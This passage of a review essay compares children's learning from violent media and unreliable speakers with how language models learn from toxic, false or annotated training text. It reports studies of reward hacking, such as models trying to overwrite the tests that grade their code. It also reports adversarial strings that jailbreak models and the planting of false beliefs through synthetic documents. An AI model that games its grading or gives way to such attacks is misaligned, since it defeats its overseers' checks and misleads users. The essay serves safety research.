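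The advantage is smaller on RealToxicityPrompts. Medium steering of the 4chan-trained model gave a score of 14.3 at a loss of 2.85, and strong steering of the clean model gave 13.3 at 2.88, which is practically a tie. The lowest toxicity scores also came with much higher loss. Strong steering raised the 4chan-trained model's loss by 0.61 nats, so it typically gave the correct next token little more than half its former probability. Medium and strong steering did more damage to the 4chan-trained model than to the clean one, whereas one might expect less damage if 4chan text had simply made toxicity less entangled with everything else. Still, the 4chan-trained model could lose a great deal of toxicity with only a small increase in loss.

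The toxicity of the steered models' output fell as the share of 4chan text in their training data rose to 10 per cent. Beyond that it rose again, though it stayed below that of the steered model trained without 4chan text. Li and colleagues did not establish why. They advised developers to find the best proportion by experiment and warned against using 25 per cent, which they had included only to make sure they found the turning point.

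Like steering, direct preference optimization (DPO), a common way of post-training a model on pairs of better and worse replies, worked better after exposure to 4chan. After DPO, the clean model scored 38.9 on ToxiGen and 29.7 on RealToxicityPrompts, whereas the model with 10 per cent 4chan text scored 27.5 and 13.0, at almost the same loss. This is probably the most important result for developers, since they already use this kind of post-training routinely. Training on example instructions and answers showed the same pattern, but the gain on ToxiGen was less than two points. Both methods produced their best ToxiGen score at 15 per cent 4chan text, so the turning point depends somewhat on the treatment.

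Li and colleagues also attacked the models with strings of text optimized to make them comply with harmful requests. Without steering, the attack succeeded at least 80 per cent of the time on both models. Strong steering reduced this to 46 per cent for the clean model and 38.5 per cent for the 4chan-trained one. The gap between the two models is 15 requests out of 200, which could be due to chance.

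### A remedy that people cannot use

Training on 4chan text made the models better at recognising abuse but, without steering, also more inclined to produce it. People can also recognise bad behaviour and still imitate it. The nursery-school children who watched Rocky take Johnny's toys called Rocky wicked but copied him anyway.

Researchers could find a direction for toxicity inside the model and push its activations the other way, which nobody can do to a child who has watched a violent film. Steering also gives the model no lesson to remember and no expectation of punishment like the one that presumably restrained Bandura's children. If someone turns steering off, the 4chan-trained model is again more abusive than the model trained without 4chan text.

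The case for exposing the model to abuse therefore depends on a later correction that parents and broadcasters can't make. A parent who followed the same plan would let a child hear more abuse and become more abusive, and would then be unable to correct it. The first row of the table, where exposure only made things worse, is the relevant one for people.

People can, however, tell each other to be respectful, and this instruction also worked better on the 4chan-trained model. It nearly halved that model's score on RealToxicityPrompts but barely changed the clean model's. This fits the suggestion that speakers need to know what is offensive to avoid it. But a base model only continues text, so the 4chan-trained model may just have been better at predicting which text would follow a request for respectful language.

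### Larger models and other kinds of harm

The experiment is too narrow to give the "definitive answer" that Li and colleagues claimed on whether to filter toxic data. It used one small model design and one kind of harm, and all the added toxic text came from one forum. Posts on 4chan differ from ordinary web pages in slang, subject and format as well as toxicity, which may have made the toxic material unusually easy for the models to distinguish. Abuse scattered across otherwise normal pages might not have the same effect.

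The toxicity scores also depend on one automatic rater, Perspective API, which may miss contempt expressed in polite language. Repeating the measurements exactly will soon be difficult, because the API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026 as the service's last day.

Later studies support parts of the argument, though none of those described here repeats the 4chan experiment on a larger model. In *Safety Pretraining*, researchers gave models with 1.7 billion weights safety training, then trained them further on harmless mathematics problems. Afterwards, models pretrained only on the safest web pages complied with 43.8 per cent of harmful requests, compared with 38.8 per cent for models pretrained on the unfiltered pages. This fits Li and colleagues' concern about deleting too much, but the study used a different measure, and filtering may also have removed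 useful variety. Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) likewise found in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* that training only on safe text produced their least safe base models. Their other training sets contained rewritten or labelled versions of harmful pages, so the result is limited evidence about the effects of raw abuse.

Li and colleagues also argued that developers should judge pretraining data by how a model behaves after post-training. Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) offer good evidence for this in *Similar Models Learn Differently*. At the end of pretraining, they trained one copy of a one-billion-weight model on harmful scenarios with critiques and another on ordinary web text. After the first stage of post-training, the two copies refused harmful requests about equally often. DPO then lowered the refusal rate by 32.2 percentage points in the web-text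 copy, but by only 24.0 points in the other. Testing the models before DPO would not have shown this difference. Post-training can also hide differences, as in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), where the gap between models trained on filtered and unfiltered data largely disappeared.

Filtering also reduces a model's general ability, at least when developers have enough computing power. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) trained models with 15 million to 7 billion weights and found that sufficiently large ones eventually predicted text better after training on unfiltered web pages than on filtered ones. The filters they tested removed pages for reasons such as language, repetition and poor quality, so this is an argument against discarding text in general rather than toxic text specifically.

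Other studies show that a model can become much less toxic without extra toxic text in its training data. *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (2026) reports a different steering method, which cut the share of toxic outputs from Llama-3.2-1B from 8.42 to 0.06 per cent. Nobody had added 4chan text to that model's training data for this purpose. The model's perplexity (the exponential of its loss, so higher is worse) rose from 17.9 to 21.1. *IF-GUIDE* (2025) takes the opposite approach to Li and colleagues and suppresses the influence of toxic passages during training. Combined with post-training, it produced models 10 to 30 times less toxic than models trained without any countermeasure. The IF-GUIDE models reportedly lack the internal toxic directions that steering relies on. None of these studies compared its method with a 4chan-trained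 model under the same conditions, so they don't show which approach is best.

The results also differ for dangerous knowledge. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in for such knowledge. They trained models with up to 1.8 billion weights on text with the medical content removed, then taught them to refuse medical questions. Models trained without individual medical tokens refused these questions twice as often as unfiltered models, without refusing noticeably more ordinary requests. Removing these tokens therefore made refusal easier to teach. Removing entire medical documents worked badly, because the resulting models refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

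Rathi and Radford explain why this need not contradict the 4chan result. A model can refuse medical questions just because they contain unfamiliar words. It can't detect abuse that way, because most words in an insult also appear in harmless text, so it needs examples to learn when they are abusive. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), which studied the removal of text related to biological threats, similarly suggests that harmful data may help with general tendencies such as toxicity, which require no precise knowledge, while filtering works for specialised scientific information. A developer who accepted both results could delete technical material about biological weapons but keep some abusive forum posts.

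## Preschoolers who discount an unreliable speaker, and models told where a text comes from

Li and colleagues trained a model on a mix of 4chan posts and ordinary web pages without labeling which was which. People, by contrast, usually know who is speaking, and many three- and four-year-olds already learn more readily from someone who has been right before, a habit psychologists call selective trust. Researchers have since tried telling language models where their training text comes from, or how abusive it is, and some of the results look like selective trust.

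### The speaker who gets the names wrong

In *Trust in Testimony*, Koenig, Clément and Harris (2004) introduced three- and four-year-olds to two people, one who named familiar objects correctly and one who misnamed them. The children could then learn names for unfamiliar objects from the same two people. As a group, the children could tell who had been wrong. Those who identified the reliable or unreliable speaker in both of two tasks preferred the reliable speaker's new words, while children who were less consistent accepted new words from either speaker.

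A preference like this could mean that children trust accurate speakers more, trust inaccurate speakers less, or both. Corriveau and colleagues (2012) tested these possibilities by adding a neutral speaker. Four-year-olds preferred an accurate speaker to a neutral one and a neutral speaker to an inaccurate one. Three-year-olds avoided the inaccurate speaker but showed no preference between the accurate and neutral ones, so they seem to assume speakers are accurate and notice only mistakes.

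*The role of epistemic and social characteristics in children's selective trust* (Tong, Wang and Danovitch, 2020) combined 51 studies, containing 88 experiments with children aged three to six, in three meta-analyses. On average, children had a medium-to-large preference for the more knowledgeable speaker (by convention, a medium effect is about 0.5 standard deviations and a large one about 0.8). Four-year-olds were more likely than three-year-olds to side with that speaker. Children also had a medium-to-large preference for speakers with good social qualities, such as being nice. When the more knowledgeable speaker had less appealing social qualities, children aged four to six consistently favoured knowledge, but three-year-olds did not.

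Children may learn less from an unreliable speaker just because they pay less attention to someone who behaves oddly. Schmid, Bleijlevens and colleagues (2024), in *The cognitive underpinnings and early development of children's selective trust*, tested this with eye-tracking in three studies of 139 children. Five-year-olds' choices did not depend on where they looked, but on a view they had formed of the particular speaker. Two-year-olds showed no selective trust, although they could learn words in equally demanding tasks that didn't require them to judge anyone's reliability. The age at which selective trust begins is still unsettled, because Sobel and Finiasz (2020), in *How Children Learn from Others*, reviewed 63 papers on 6,525 participants and concluded that it was present even in the youngest samples.

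### Copying pointless actions and following the majority

Selective trust is also less of a general skill than these averages suggest. *Savvy or haphazard?* tested 176 children aged three to six on tasks with different clues to a speaker's knowledge: past accuracy, apparent confidence, and whether the speaker had been able to see the relevant facts. How well a child used one clue mostly did not predict how well they used the others.

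Children also copy visibly useless actions. In 2005, Victoria Horner and Andrew Whiten showed three- and four-year-olds how to get a reward out of a puzzle box. The demonstration included poking a stick into the top of the box, which achieved nothing. When the box was transparent, making this obvious, young chimpanzees skipped the useless step, but the children still copied it. Psychologists call this over-imitation. Derek Lyons and colleagues found in 2007 that it continued even after they had told children to do only what was necessary. It may be a reasonable policy for children, since the adults around them know more and many useful customs look pointless to a beginner.

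Being outnumbered also influences children's answers. Daniel Haun and Michael Tomasello reported in 2011 that four-year-olds often went along with three other children whose answer contradicted the picture in front of them. They did so more when they had to answer aloud than when they could answer privately, which suggests that some knew the right answer but didn't say it. So a child who privately discounts what a speaker says may still go along with the speaker in public.

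### What the loss ignores

In pretraining, a token from a hate forum counts as much toward the loss as a token from an encyclopedia. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, contrast this with people, who adjust what they take from a text according to its source. Their example is documents about Tim Cook of Apple, which range from biographies to a meme about how he doesn't cook any more. When developers repeat the encyclopedia or leave out the forum, the developers rather than the model are making the selection.

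A model may still rely more on some of what it reads than on the rest, even if training counts it all equally. A true statement in one document often helps the model predict other documents. Knowing from an encyclopedia that Cleopatra was a queen makes history essays, quizzes and film reviews easier to predict, whereas a false claim from a forum helps mainly with posts that repeat it. Training could therefore favour storing claims from some sources in a form that carries over to other text.

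### Tags with a track record

Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, tested this idea with a model of 2.8 billion weights and a dataset of 4,000 famous people. They replaced the names with meaningless aliases and trained the model on questions with their answers, such as what "xyz" did for a living (queen). Separate training examples defined the aliases, for instance by stating that xyz was Cleopatra. Each definition began with one of two tags, both random strings of characters, and only the definitions with the first tag fitted the answers.

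In the next stage, the model trained only on definitions of new aliases. A third had the reliable tag, a third had the unreliable one, and a third had a new tag for comparison. This time all the definitions were correct and no questions accompanied them, so nothing in this stage rewarded the model for treating the tags differently. When the researchers then asked about the new aliases, the model still answered better for those with the reliable tag than for those with the unreliable one. The effect was small but statistically clear across 20 repetitions. The training loss was essentially the same for the definitions under both tags, so the model had learned to predict them equally well but made more use of those with the reliable tag when answering questions.

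Of these experiments, this one is the closest to the study by Koenig and colleagues, because a source's past accuracy changed how much the model learned from its new statements. The strength of the effect depended on the source's record. A tag that was right only half the time made no difference. When the first tag was right 95 per cent of the time and the second was wrong 95 per cent of the time, the model made more use of the first tag's occasional false definitions than of the second tag's occasional true ones.

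One result fits less well. When the researchers asked directly for the name behind an alias, the model did better with definitions under the new tag, which had no track record, than with those under the reliable tag. They could not explain this. The three-year-olds showed a similar pattern, trusting a speaker less for errors but not more for accuracy, though the resemblance may be a coincidence. The effect also first became noticeable in models with about a billion weights, and all the data were artificial.

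Part of the explanation may lie in gradients. A text's gradient lists how a small change in each weight would affect the loss on that text. Krasheninnikov and colleagues compared the gradient for each definition with the gradients for the matching questions and answers:

alignment = (g_definition · g_answer) / (|g_definition| × |g_answer|)

This is the cosine of the angle between the two, so a higher value means learning the definition also moves the model further towards the right answer. Alignment was higher for definitions with the reliable tag, even before the model had trained on any of the new definitions. The researchers also used linear probes to look for traces of the tag in the model's activations while it answered questions. With their standard wording, the probes could not identify which tag had introduced an alias, so the model probably wasn't recalling the source and then discounting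 it. The children in the 2004 study, by contrast, were selective only if they could consistently say who had been wrong.

*Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) gives a more intellectual description, in which the model infers a source's reliability by comparing the source's claims with what proved true elsewhere in the data. This fits the overall result well, but the failed probes give reason to doubt that the model repeats any such inference when it answers.

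### False documents from respectable institutions

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, found little sign of selective trust in a much larger model trained on documents that looked more like real text. They wrote false facts into synthetic news articles, textbook passages and other documents, and trained a 70-billion-weight model on 40,000 of them for each fact, mixed with ordinary web pages. One false fact was that professionals bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. The trained model used the higher temperature in recipes and defended it in arguments.

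The researchers then varied how credible the documents seemed. One version attributed the claims to well-known people and institutions, another to invented ones, and a third to no identifiable source. The model learned the false facts about equally well from all three. Replacing technical language with everyday language weakened belief on some tests, but it also made the documents more generic, so it is unclear which change was responsible.

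Explicit warnings had surprisingly little effect. The researchers opened every document with a statement that it was synthetic and that someone had inserted it to make language models believe something false. In some versions, they also listed the false parts. The warnings weakened belief in blatant falsehoods, such as an inverse cube law of gravity, but had little or no effect on belief in more plausible ones. When asked, the model could easily recognise from the warning that a document was false, but training on the documents still changed its answers.

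Slocum and colleagues found that a different kind of notice worked. They turned the material into conversations and added an instruction saying the facts were false and the assistant must pretend they were true. Once they removed the instruction, the model no longer expressed the false beliefs. They suggest that the training changed a character the model was playing and did not affect its usual, truthful one. The same instruction was less effective when placed before an ordinary document.

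The result probably differs from the tag experiment's because of what the rest of the training data rewarded. In Krasheninnikov's experiment, definitions with the unreliable tag had a history of being wrong, and relying on them made the answers harder to predict. Slocum's warning had no history of appearing with false claims, and thousands of documents agreed with one another about the cakes. A preschooler can start to discount a speaker after hearing them misname a few familiar objects, because the child already knows what a cup is called and expects someone who gets that wrong to be wrong about other things.

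A source can also influence a model's answer without any training on it, even when the model has been told to ignore it. *The SMeL Test* (2025) gave models two sources to summarise, with instructions to disregard the unreliable one. In one comparison, that source still influenced 43 per cent of summaries by Llama 3.3 70B and 24 per cent of those by Gemini 2.5 Pro. Both models are now old, and newer ones may do better.

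### Putting the address at the top

Gao and colleagues began each document with the name of its website for the first 90 per cent of pretraining, though they were not trying to teach the model whom to trust. They did not count the loss on the name. For the last 10 per cent, they left the name out so that the model would also work without it. A model with 1.6 billion weights trained this way on 160 billion tokens did as well, on average across ten question-answering tasks, as an ordinary model trained on 240 billion.

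They then varied the label to find out what made it useful:

| Label in front of each document | Average score (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 55.7 |
| Only the ending of the site's name, such as "org" | 56.2 |
| Name of the site | 56.7 |
| Random string standing for the site | 56.7 |
| Machine-written topic, such as "gaming forum" | 56.6 |
| Full web address | 56.8 |

The gains are modest, and the researchers trained each model only once. But random strings worked as well as real source names, which suggests that the model didn't benefit from Wikipedia's good reputation and that the label needed only to show which documents belonged together. A model could in principle still learn which groups are dependable, as Krasheninnikov's did with random tags. Gao and colleagues consider this possible, but think the labels may equally help a model organise its material without any information about quality.

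Quality scores test this more directly. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) reported that adding web addresses accelerated training but adding scores for educational quality did not. Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond URLs*, found that the precision of the score mattered. When each document began with a score rounded to one of three levels, a model averaged 46.6 per cent on nine tasks, against 46.7 without labels. When the steps were roughly ten times finer, it averaged 47.3 and needed only 60 billion tokens to match a model trained on 100 billion without labels. A learner that used the scores to decide whom to believe should have gained something from three levels. However, every document had already passed a quality filter, so the three levels only separated good pages from better ones.

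The labels do let users choose which kind of source the model imitates. Gao and colleagues put different web addresses before questions from a commonsense test. Their model answered 54.7 per cent correctly with no address, 60.9 per cent with the address of a trivia site and 53.6 per cent with that of 4chan. In separate tests of freely generated text, the model was several times less likely to produce toxic passages when given Wikipedia's address than in ordinary generation. The weights were the same in every case, so the address changed which of its abilities and habits the model showed, much as a change in incentives did for Bandura's children.

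Labelling can have a drawback. In *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025), researchers trained models on artificial languages whose hidden structure they knew. Models trained with labels were worse at working out that structure from a short unlabelled prompt, though they caught up when the prompt was longer. A model that always sees a forum's name gets less practice at recognising the forum from its posts.

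### Labelling abuse as abuse

A website's name is only a rough guide to whether a particular passage is harmful. *Adding Instructions during Pretraining* (2023) used Perspective API to score training text in samples of 2,000 tokens, then added information about toxicity to the text. A collection of books had the highest proportion of toxic samples, at 18 per cent. Tomasz Korbak and colleagues similarly put a score for human preferences in front of training text. In models with about 100 million weights, this reduced toxicity more than fine-tuning did.

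*Safety Pretraining* describes a way to mark unsafe text when training models with 1.7 billion weights. The researchers inserted a special marker, meaning "potentially unsafe content", at random positions in each unsafe passage, amounting to 5 per cent of its length, and never put it in safe text. The models therefore learned to predict the marker when a passage was turning harmful. When a model generates text, a search procedure can compare several continuations, discard the half most likely to lead to the marker, and choose the most probable of the rest.

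After further training on harmless mathematics problems, the model with markers in its pretraining data complied with about 8 per cent of harmful requests. A model given the markers only during fine-tuning complied with about 30 per cent. The timing of the markers may not explain the whole gap, because the first model's pretraining also included rewritten pages, refusals and moral lessons. Those additions alone reduced the figure to 20 per cent.

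This method gives the model a warning signal but doesn't make it reject the marked text. To predict the marker accurately, the model has to distinguish harmful text from other text, and it is still trained to predict the harmful text itself. In the search procedure, a rule written by the developers uses the warning to steer the output away from harmful text.

### Trusting a source and predicting it

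Children need true beliefs to act successfully, while a model in pretraining is trained only to predict text. A child who learns the wrong word for a cup will ask for the wrong thing and not get the cup, so it helps to discount an unreliable speaker. The model learns which source says what because that lowers its loss, and it relies less on a source's claims only if they are little help in predicting other text.

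Children and models should behave alike when the true claim is also the one that best predicts other text. Suppose an encyclopedia and a conspiracy forum give different dates for a battle, and most other documents agree with the encyclopedia. Storing the encyclopedia's date would help a model predict those documents, and a child who knew how accurate each source had been would probably choose that date too. They can also fail in similar ways. Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that a common misunderstanding, repeated often enough, could lead a model to treat the sources that spread it as reliable. Children who follow a majority can make much the same mistake.

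Children and models should behave differently when the context indicates the unreliable source. A four-year-old may well expect an adult who called a cup a shoe to misname the next object too, but this gives the child no reason to call cups shoes. A base model given a hate forum's address will continue in the forum's voice, and it will imitate that voice more faithfully the better it has learned to tell the forum from the encyclopedia. Post-training could make the Assistant avoid that voice, but Gao and colleagues did not study how their labels interact with post-training.

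Insults are a harder case than false dates, because an insult is rarely a factual claim that other documents could contradict. Without such contradictions, the process that taught Krasheninnikov's model to rely less on one tag would not work. Children at least prefer to learn from people who are nice, but this protection is weak, since children copied Rocky even while they called him mean.

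## Adults who comment on a violent film, and web text rewritten before training

A child who watches a violent film with an adult may also hear what the adult thinks of it. Psychologists have tested whether such remarks reduce imitation. Developers of language models have similarly tried adding moral comments to harmful web pages, or rewriting the pages altogether, before training a model on them.

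### An adult who stays and an adult who leaves

In an experiment David Hicks published in 1968, children watched a filmed demonstrator behave aggressively while an adult beside them approved of the aggression, disapproved of it or made no comment. Each child then had a chance to copy what they had seen, with the same adult either in the room or gone. Children who had heard approval copied more of the aggression and those who had heard disapproval copied less when the adult stayed, but the remarks made no reliable difference when the adult was gone.

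The children seem to have learned what this adult would tolerate rather than that hitting was wrong, and they had little reason to expect a scolding once the adult had left.

The effect of an outright prohibition may extend to more situations. In a thesis at Michigan State University, De Rath compared children who heard prohibitions during an aggressive film with children who watched it without instructions. After a mild frustration, the children who had heard the prohibitions imitated the film clearly less. Half of each group played in front of a neutral experimenter instead of the one who had frustrated them, and the difference remained. But an adult was still in the room, so the children may just have assumed that one adult's rule applied with another.

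Amy Nathanson and Joanne Cantor tried to change how children understood the violence. In an experiment published in 2000, they asked some primary-school children to keep the victim's feelings in mind while watching a Woody Woodpecker cartoon. Boys who weren't asked to do this scored higher afterwards on a measure of aggressive tendencies than boys who were. This approach is more likely to work when the adult is away, because it changes how the child understands the cartoon. However, Nathanson and Cantor tested the children soon after the viewing, so they did not show that the effect lasts.

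### Discussing television at home

Family researchers use the term active mediation for parents discussing whether what their children watch is acceptable and realistic. Restrictive mediation means setting rules about time or content, and coviewing means watching together. Collier, Coyne and colleagues (2016), in *Does Parental Mediation of Media Influence Child Outcomes?*, combined 57 studies in three meta-analyses, one for each strategy.

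Active mediation had a correlation of −0.08 with aggression, so children whose parents discussed media with them were very slightly less aggressive. If half of all parents discussed television with their children and half of all children counted as aggressive, this correlation would mean that 46 per cent of the children who had these discussions were aggressive, compared with 54 per cent of the others. When Collier and colleagues combined aggression with the other outcomes they studied, such as substance use, active mediation had no significant effect. Restriction had a correlation of −0.06 with the combined outcomes.

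Coviewing had a correlation of +0.09, so watching together was associated with slightly worse outcomes. Children may take a parent's silence for approval, but families who watch together may also watch more. Correlations can't distinguish between these explanations, and they could also hide a benefit of discussion if parents start commenting because a child is already aggressive.

*A matter of style*, a Dutch study that followed children aged 10 to 14 for a year, examined whether it matters how parents hold these conversations. According to *Talking to your teen about media use?*, a summary from the Amsterdam research centre CcaM, no style of active mediation helped or harmed. Inconsistent rules were associated with more exposure to violence and more aggression at the time, but none of the styles predicted aggression a year later. Commentary from parents therefore looks much less effective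 in everyday life than commentary in Hicks's laboratory, where the adult spoke during the film and then watched the child play.

### Replacing the harmful page

*Safety Pretraining* tries to imitate how adults introduce children to violence and injustice, with explanation and supervision. GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, first scored a sample of web pages for harm, from 0 (safe) to 5. Two cheaper classifiers then scored the full collection, and each page was given the higher of their two scores to miss as little harmful text as possible. Some candidate classifiers greatly overestimated harm. One gave a 4 to an article about robotic sunglasses, apparently because the article jokingly described the sun as "a massive glowing ball sending radiation right at you".

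Llama 3.1 8B, a model from Meta, then rewrote unsafe pages in formats such as podcasts and classroom lessons. One page showed a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota, with a caption and website menus. In the new version, a child asks about the picture and a parent explains that it comes from a painful time and has to do with racism. The parent's remarks are much like those of Hicks's disapproving adult. But Hicks's children saw the violence and heard the comment, whereas the rewritten page replaces the original. The researchers wanted every sentence in the new version to be safe even when read alone.

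But they turned the worst pages, those with scores of 4 and 5, into conversations in which one speaker asks for something harmful and the other politely refuses and explains why. They also used these conversations to produce articles with moral lessons.

Before any post-training, the model with the full treatment completed 11 per cent of harmful requests, compared with 44 per cent for a model trained on ordinary web text. Standard safety training brought both close to zero, but the difference reappeared after the further training on mathematics, so the researchers compared the parts of their method at that point:

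| Pretraining text | Harmful requests the model complied with (%) |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered web pages | 38.8 |
| Only pages with a score of 0 | 43.8 |
| Score 0, plus rewritten pages | 33.6 |
| The same, plus refusals | 25.1 |
| The same, plus moral lessons | 20.0 |

*Safety Pretraining* credits the moral lessons with the largest gain, but they lowered compliance with harmful requests by 5.1 percentage points, while the refusals lowered it by 8.5. Adding rewritten pages lowered it by 10.2 points compared with training on the safest pages alone, but by only 5.2 points compared with training on unfiltered pages. The researchers added each part on top of the previous ones, so the effect of each part on its own is unknown. The refusals also show a speaker turning down a harmful request, which is exactly what the test measures, so they are more like watching a good demonstrator than hearing a comment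 on a bad one.

Rewriting a page both removes the harmful passage and adds an explanation. In *Detoxification for LLM*, Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026) removed the harmful language without adding an explanation. They had a model rewrite a collection of hate speech while keeping as much of its meaning as possible. A second model, trained on the original hate speech, helped identify words to suppress. They then fine-tuned GPT2-XL, a version of GPT-2, on the result. When the model continued an opening 25 times, the chance that at least one continuation was toxic fell from 42 to 18 per cent. Further training on any inoffensive text might have achieved some of this. Even so, rewritten text can evidently help make a model less toxic even if it doesn't condemn abuse.

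The best time to introduce such material depends on how the model will generate text. Sam and colleagues introduced the rewritten pages and refusals either at the start of pretraining or after 20 or 60 per cent of it, using only safe pages until then. With ordinary sampling, the base models that received the material later were the safest. When the researchers also used markers for unsafe text and a search procedure that avoided them, introducing the material at the start worked best. Sam and colleagues note that people, too, often learn language and arithmetic before they learn about wars, but the researchers had no direct evidence that a delay helps models for a similar reason.

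### What a comment does to the loss

A child hears disapproval from someone whose approval matters, and who may be watching the next time the child picks up a mallet. A model in pretraining has nobody to please. A disapproving comment after a harmful passage is like the moderator's ban at the end of an abusive thread, and leaves the loss on the passage unchanged. If the comment comes first, the total loss on the two is

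loss = −log p(comment) − log p(passage | comment)

The second term is the loss on the passage, given the comment before it. Training therefore makes the harmful passage more probable after a warning, which is the opposite of what the warning's writer wanted. Rewriting avoids both problems because the model never trains on the original passage.

A comment could still influence behaviour indirectly. The same weights produce the harmful passage, the comment and everything else, so learning to write disapproving remarks might change what the model does elsewhere, though the formula doesn't show whether it will.

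Tsogt-Ochir Enkhbayar tested this with insecure computer code in *Learning from Negative Examples*. A model with three billion weights wrote insecure code in 16.7 per cent of its answers before fine-tuning, 83.3 per cent after fine-tuning on insecure code presented as correct, and 76.7 per cent after fine-tuning on insecure code surrounded by warnings such as "DO NOT USE". The test requests contained no warnings, but the model trained on the warnings included one in every answer, because it had learned the warning and the insecure code as a single pattern.

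All the rates for insecure code are multiples of a thirtieth, so each may come from as few as 30 answers, which would be too few to rule out a moderate benefit from the warnings. Another group trained on prose that described the security flaws but contained no insecure code, and its rate was only 33.3 per cent. That favours removing the harmful act from the text over adding a warning. The disclaimers that Slocum and colleagues put on false documents were similarly weak, reducing belief only in the most blatant falsehoods.

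### Comments in the Assistant's own voice

In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) had more success with comments that left the harmful text in place. They added comments to about a tenth of their training documents, including every page with a harm score of 3 or more and an equal amount of harmless text. Another model wrote the comments, following a written set of principles called a constitution. Each comment appeared at a random point in a page and responded only to the text before it, as a parent might speak up halfway through a film. The comments were in the first person, and each followed a special marker that later introduced the Assistant's replies.

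The main experiment used models with 3 billion weights, trained on 500 billion tokens. After giving the models the same post-training, the researchers tested them on moral dilemmas, such as whether an AI should report fabricated results in a trial of a life-saving drug. The model trained with comments throughout pretraining preferred the risky option about 18 percentage points less often than the model trained without them. Comments introduced only near the end of pretraining brought no such improvement, but they did make the model better at resisting attempts to extract harmful answers.

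The voice of the comments also mattered. In smaller models, third-person comments and neutral summaries of the page barely improved how often the model chose answers that fitted the constitution. The improvement on the dilemmas also appeared only when post-training used replies written in the same voice as the comments, and not when it used ordinary replies to the same requests.

These results fit the persona selection model. From the comments, the model learned to write as a speaker who disapproves of harmful text, and post-training then turned that speaker into the Assistant. A child who comes to share a parent's standards also learns to make the judgments the parent used to make, though nobody can arrange this so directly. Minder and colleagues also removed every post-training example that cited particular articles of the constitution. The model still cited those articles about a fifth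 as often as it would have with the examples included, because it had learned them from the comments on web pages and applied them in its own replies.

The evidence for better values comes from the probabilities the models assigned to fixed answers, because models of this size often hedge or refuse when they write freely. Assigning a higher probability to the better answer is only limited evidence that a model would behave well during a long task.

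### Documents about what Claude does

In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (2025), Hu, Wright and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, trained several base models on documents that described how Claude behaves, without demonstrating reward hacking or expressing disapproval of it. Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task, such as exaggerating a phone's features in a review that is supposed to be persuasive. The researchers generated one set of documents in which Claude always does this when it can and another in which it never does. After training, they gave the models tasks that gave them an incentive to cheat. The table shows the results for the two most capable models, the largest in an internal series and a version of Claude Haiku.

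| Model | Reward hacking before (%) | After "Claude always does it" (%) | After "Claude never does it" (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest internal model | 4.7 | 9.1 | 3.5 |
| Haiku | 4.1 | 7.2 | 2.9 |

The documents moved behaviour in the direction they described, although two smaller models each failed to respond to one of the sets. Such documents are closer to telling a child what sort of child she is than to telling her what is wrong. This difference may explain why they worked when third-person comments had little effect in the study by Minder and colleagues. A statement about Claude predicts what the Assistant will do, whereas a general remark that cheating is bad need not be about the Assistant.

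Reassuring documents can still lead a model to write more about the wrong thing. Some documents in the second set explained that following the user's wishes is the best way to maximise reward. After training on that set, the largest model cheated less but wrote about maximising reward in 2.2 per cent of its private notes, up from 0.5 per cent.

Realistic post-training removed the worst effects, such as attempts to overwrite the tests that graded the model's code, and left at most small changes in ordinary reward hacking. Hu and colleagues also used far more documents on one subject than training data would normally contain. The two sets had about 92 million and 150 million tokens, and all of the documents were placed at the end of pretraining.

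A 2026 *research note on negated reward hacking* adds warnings to documents that describe specific ways of cheating on coding tests. Models learned about the tricks with or without the warnings, and both groups later cheated at roughly similar rates when training rewarded it. But the experiment had only two runs per group, and the models mostly cheated by copying out the expected answers, which was not one of the tricks in the documents. The experiment is therefore better evidence that warnings don't stop models from learning about cheating than that warnings don't stop them from doing it.

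### Testing a model after the commentary has gone

Hicks separated the effect of an adult's remarks from the effect of the adult's presence, and the same design would work for language models. Researchers would train copies of one model on the same harmful passages with disapproving, approving or neutral comments of equal length. They would then test each copy both with a cue that commentary is likely, such as the marker that preceded the comments, and without one. If h is the share of outputs that are harmful, the two quantities to compare are

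effect with the cue = h(neutral comments, cue) − h(disapproving comments, cue)

effect without the cue = h(neutral comments, no cue) − h(disapproving comments, no cue)

If only the first is positive, the model has learned to behave differently where disapproving words are likely, and the result resembles Hicks's. If the second is positive too, the comments have changed what the model does even when nothing in the text suggests that anyone will object. Enkhbayar's models added their own commentary, so the researchers would also have to prevent that, for example by starting each answer partway into the code. Training another copy on rewritten pages would show how much removing the harmful passage helps.

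Minder and colleagues have come closest to running this experiment. After post-training, they replaced the special marker before the Assistant's replies with an ordinary word. All the models became much easier to talk into harmful answers, and those trained with comments lost the most resistance. Their refusals depended on the marker, as the restraint of Hicks's children depended on the adult. But their choices in the moral dilemmas hardly changed, and the models that had seen comments from the start kept their lead. Post-training had also taught these models to reply in the commentator's voice, so we can't tell from this test whether comments in pretraining alone would have been enough.

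## Boys who wished to be the warrior, and models trained on stories about people

Minder and colleagues found that comments on harmful text changed a model most when they were written in the voice that later became the Assistant's. People are also influenced more by some characters than by others, partly because they identify with them. A boy may wish to be like a character without feeling similar to him. Psychologists have studied both feelings using video games, and other researchers have begun to test whether language models also take after some characters more than others.

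### The wish to be a warrior

Konijn, Bijvank and Bushman (2007) studied the wish to be the warrior in *I wish I were a warrior*. They randomly assigned 112 Dutch adolescent boys of low educational ability to play a violent or non-violent game that was either realistic or set in a fantasy world. Each boy then competed against a partner in a reaction-time test in which the winner could blast the loser with noise through headphones. The researchers told the boys that high noise levels could cause permanent hearing damage. The partner was fictitious, and the researchers measured aggression by the loudness each boy chose.

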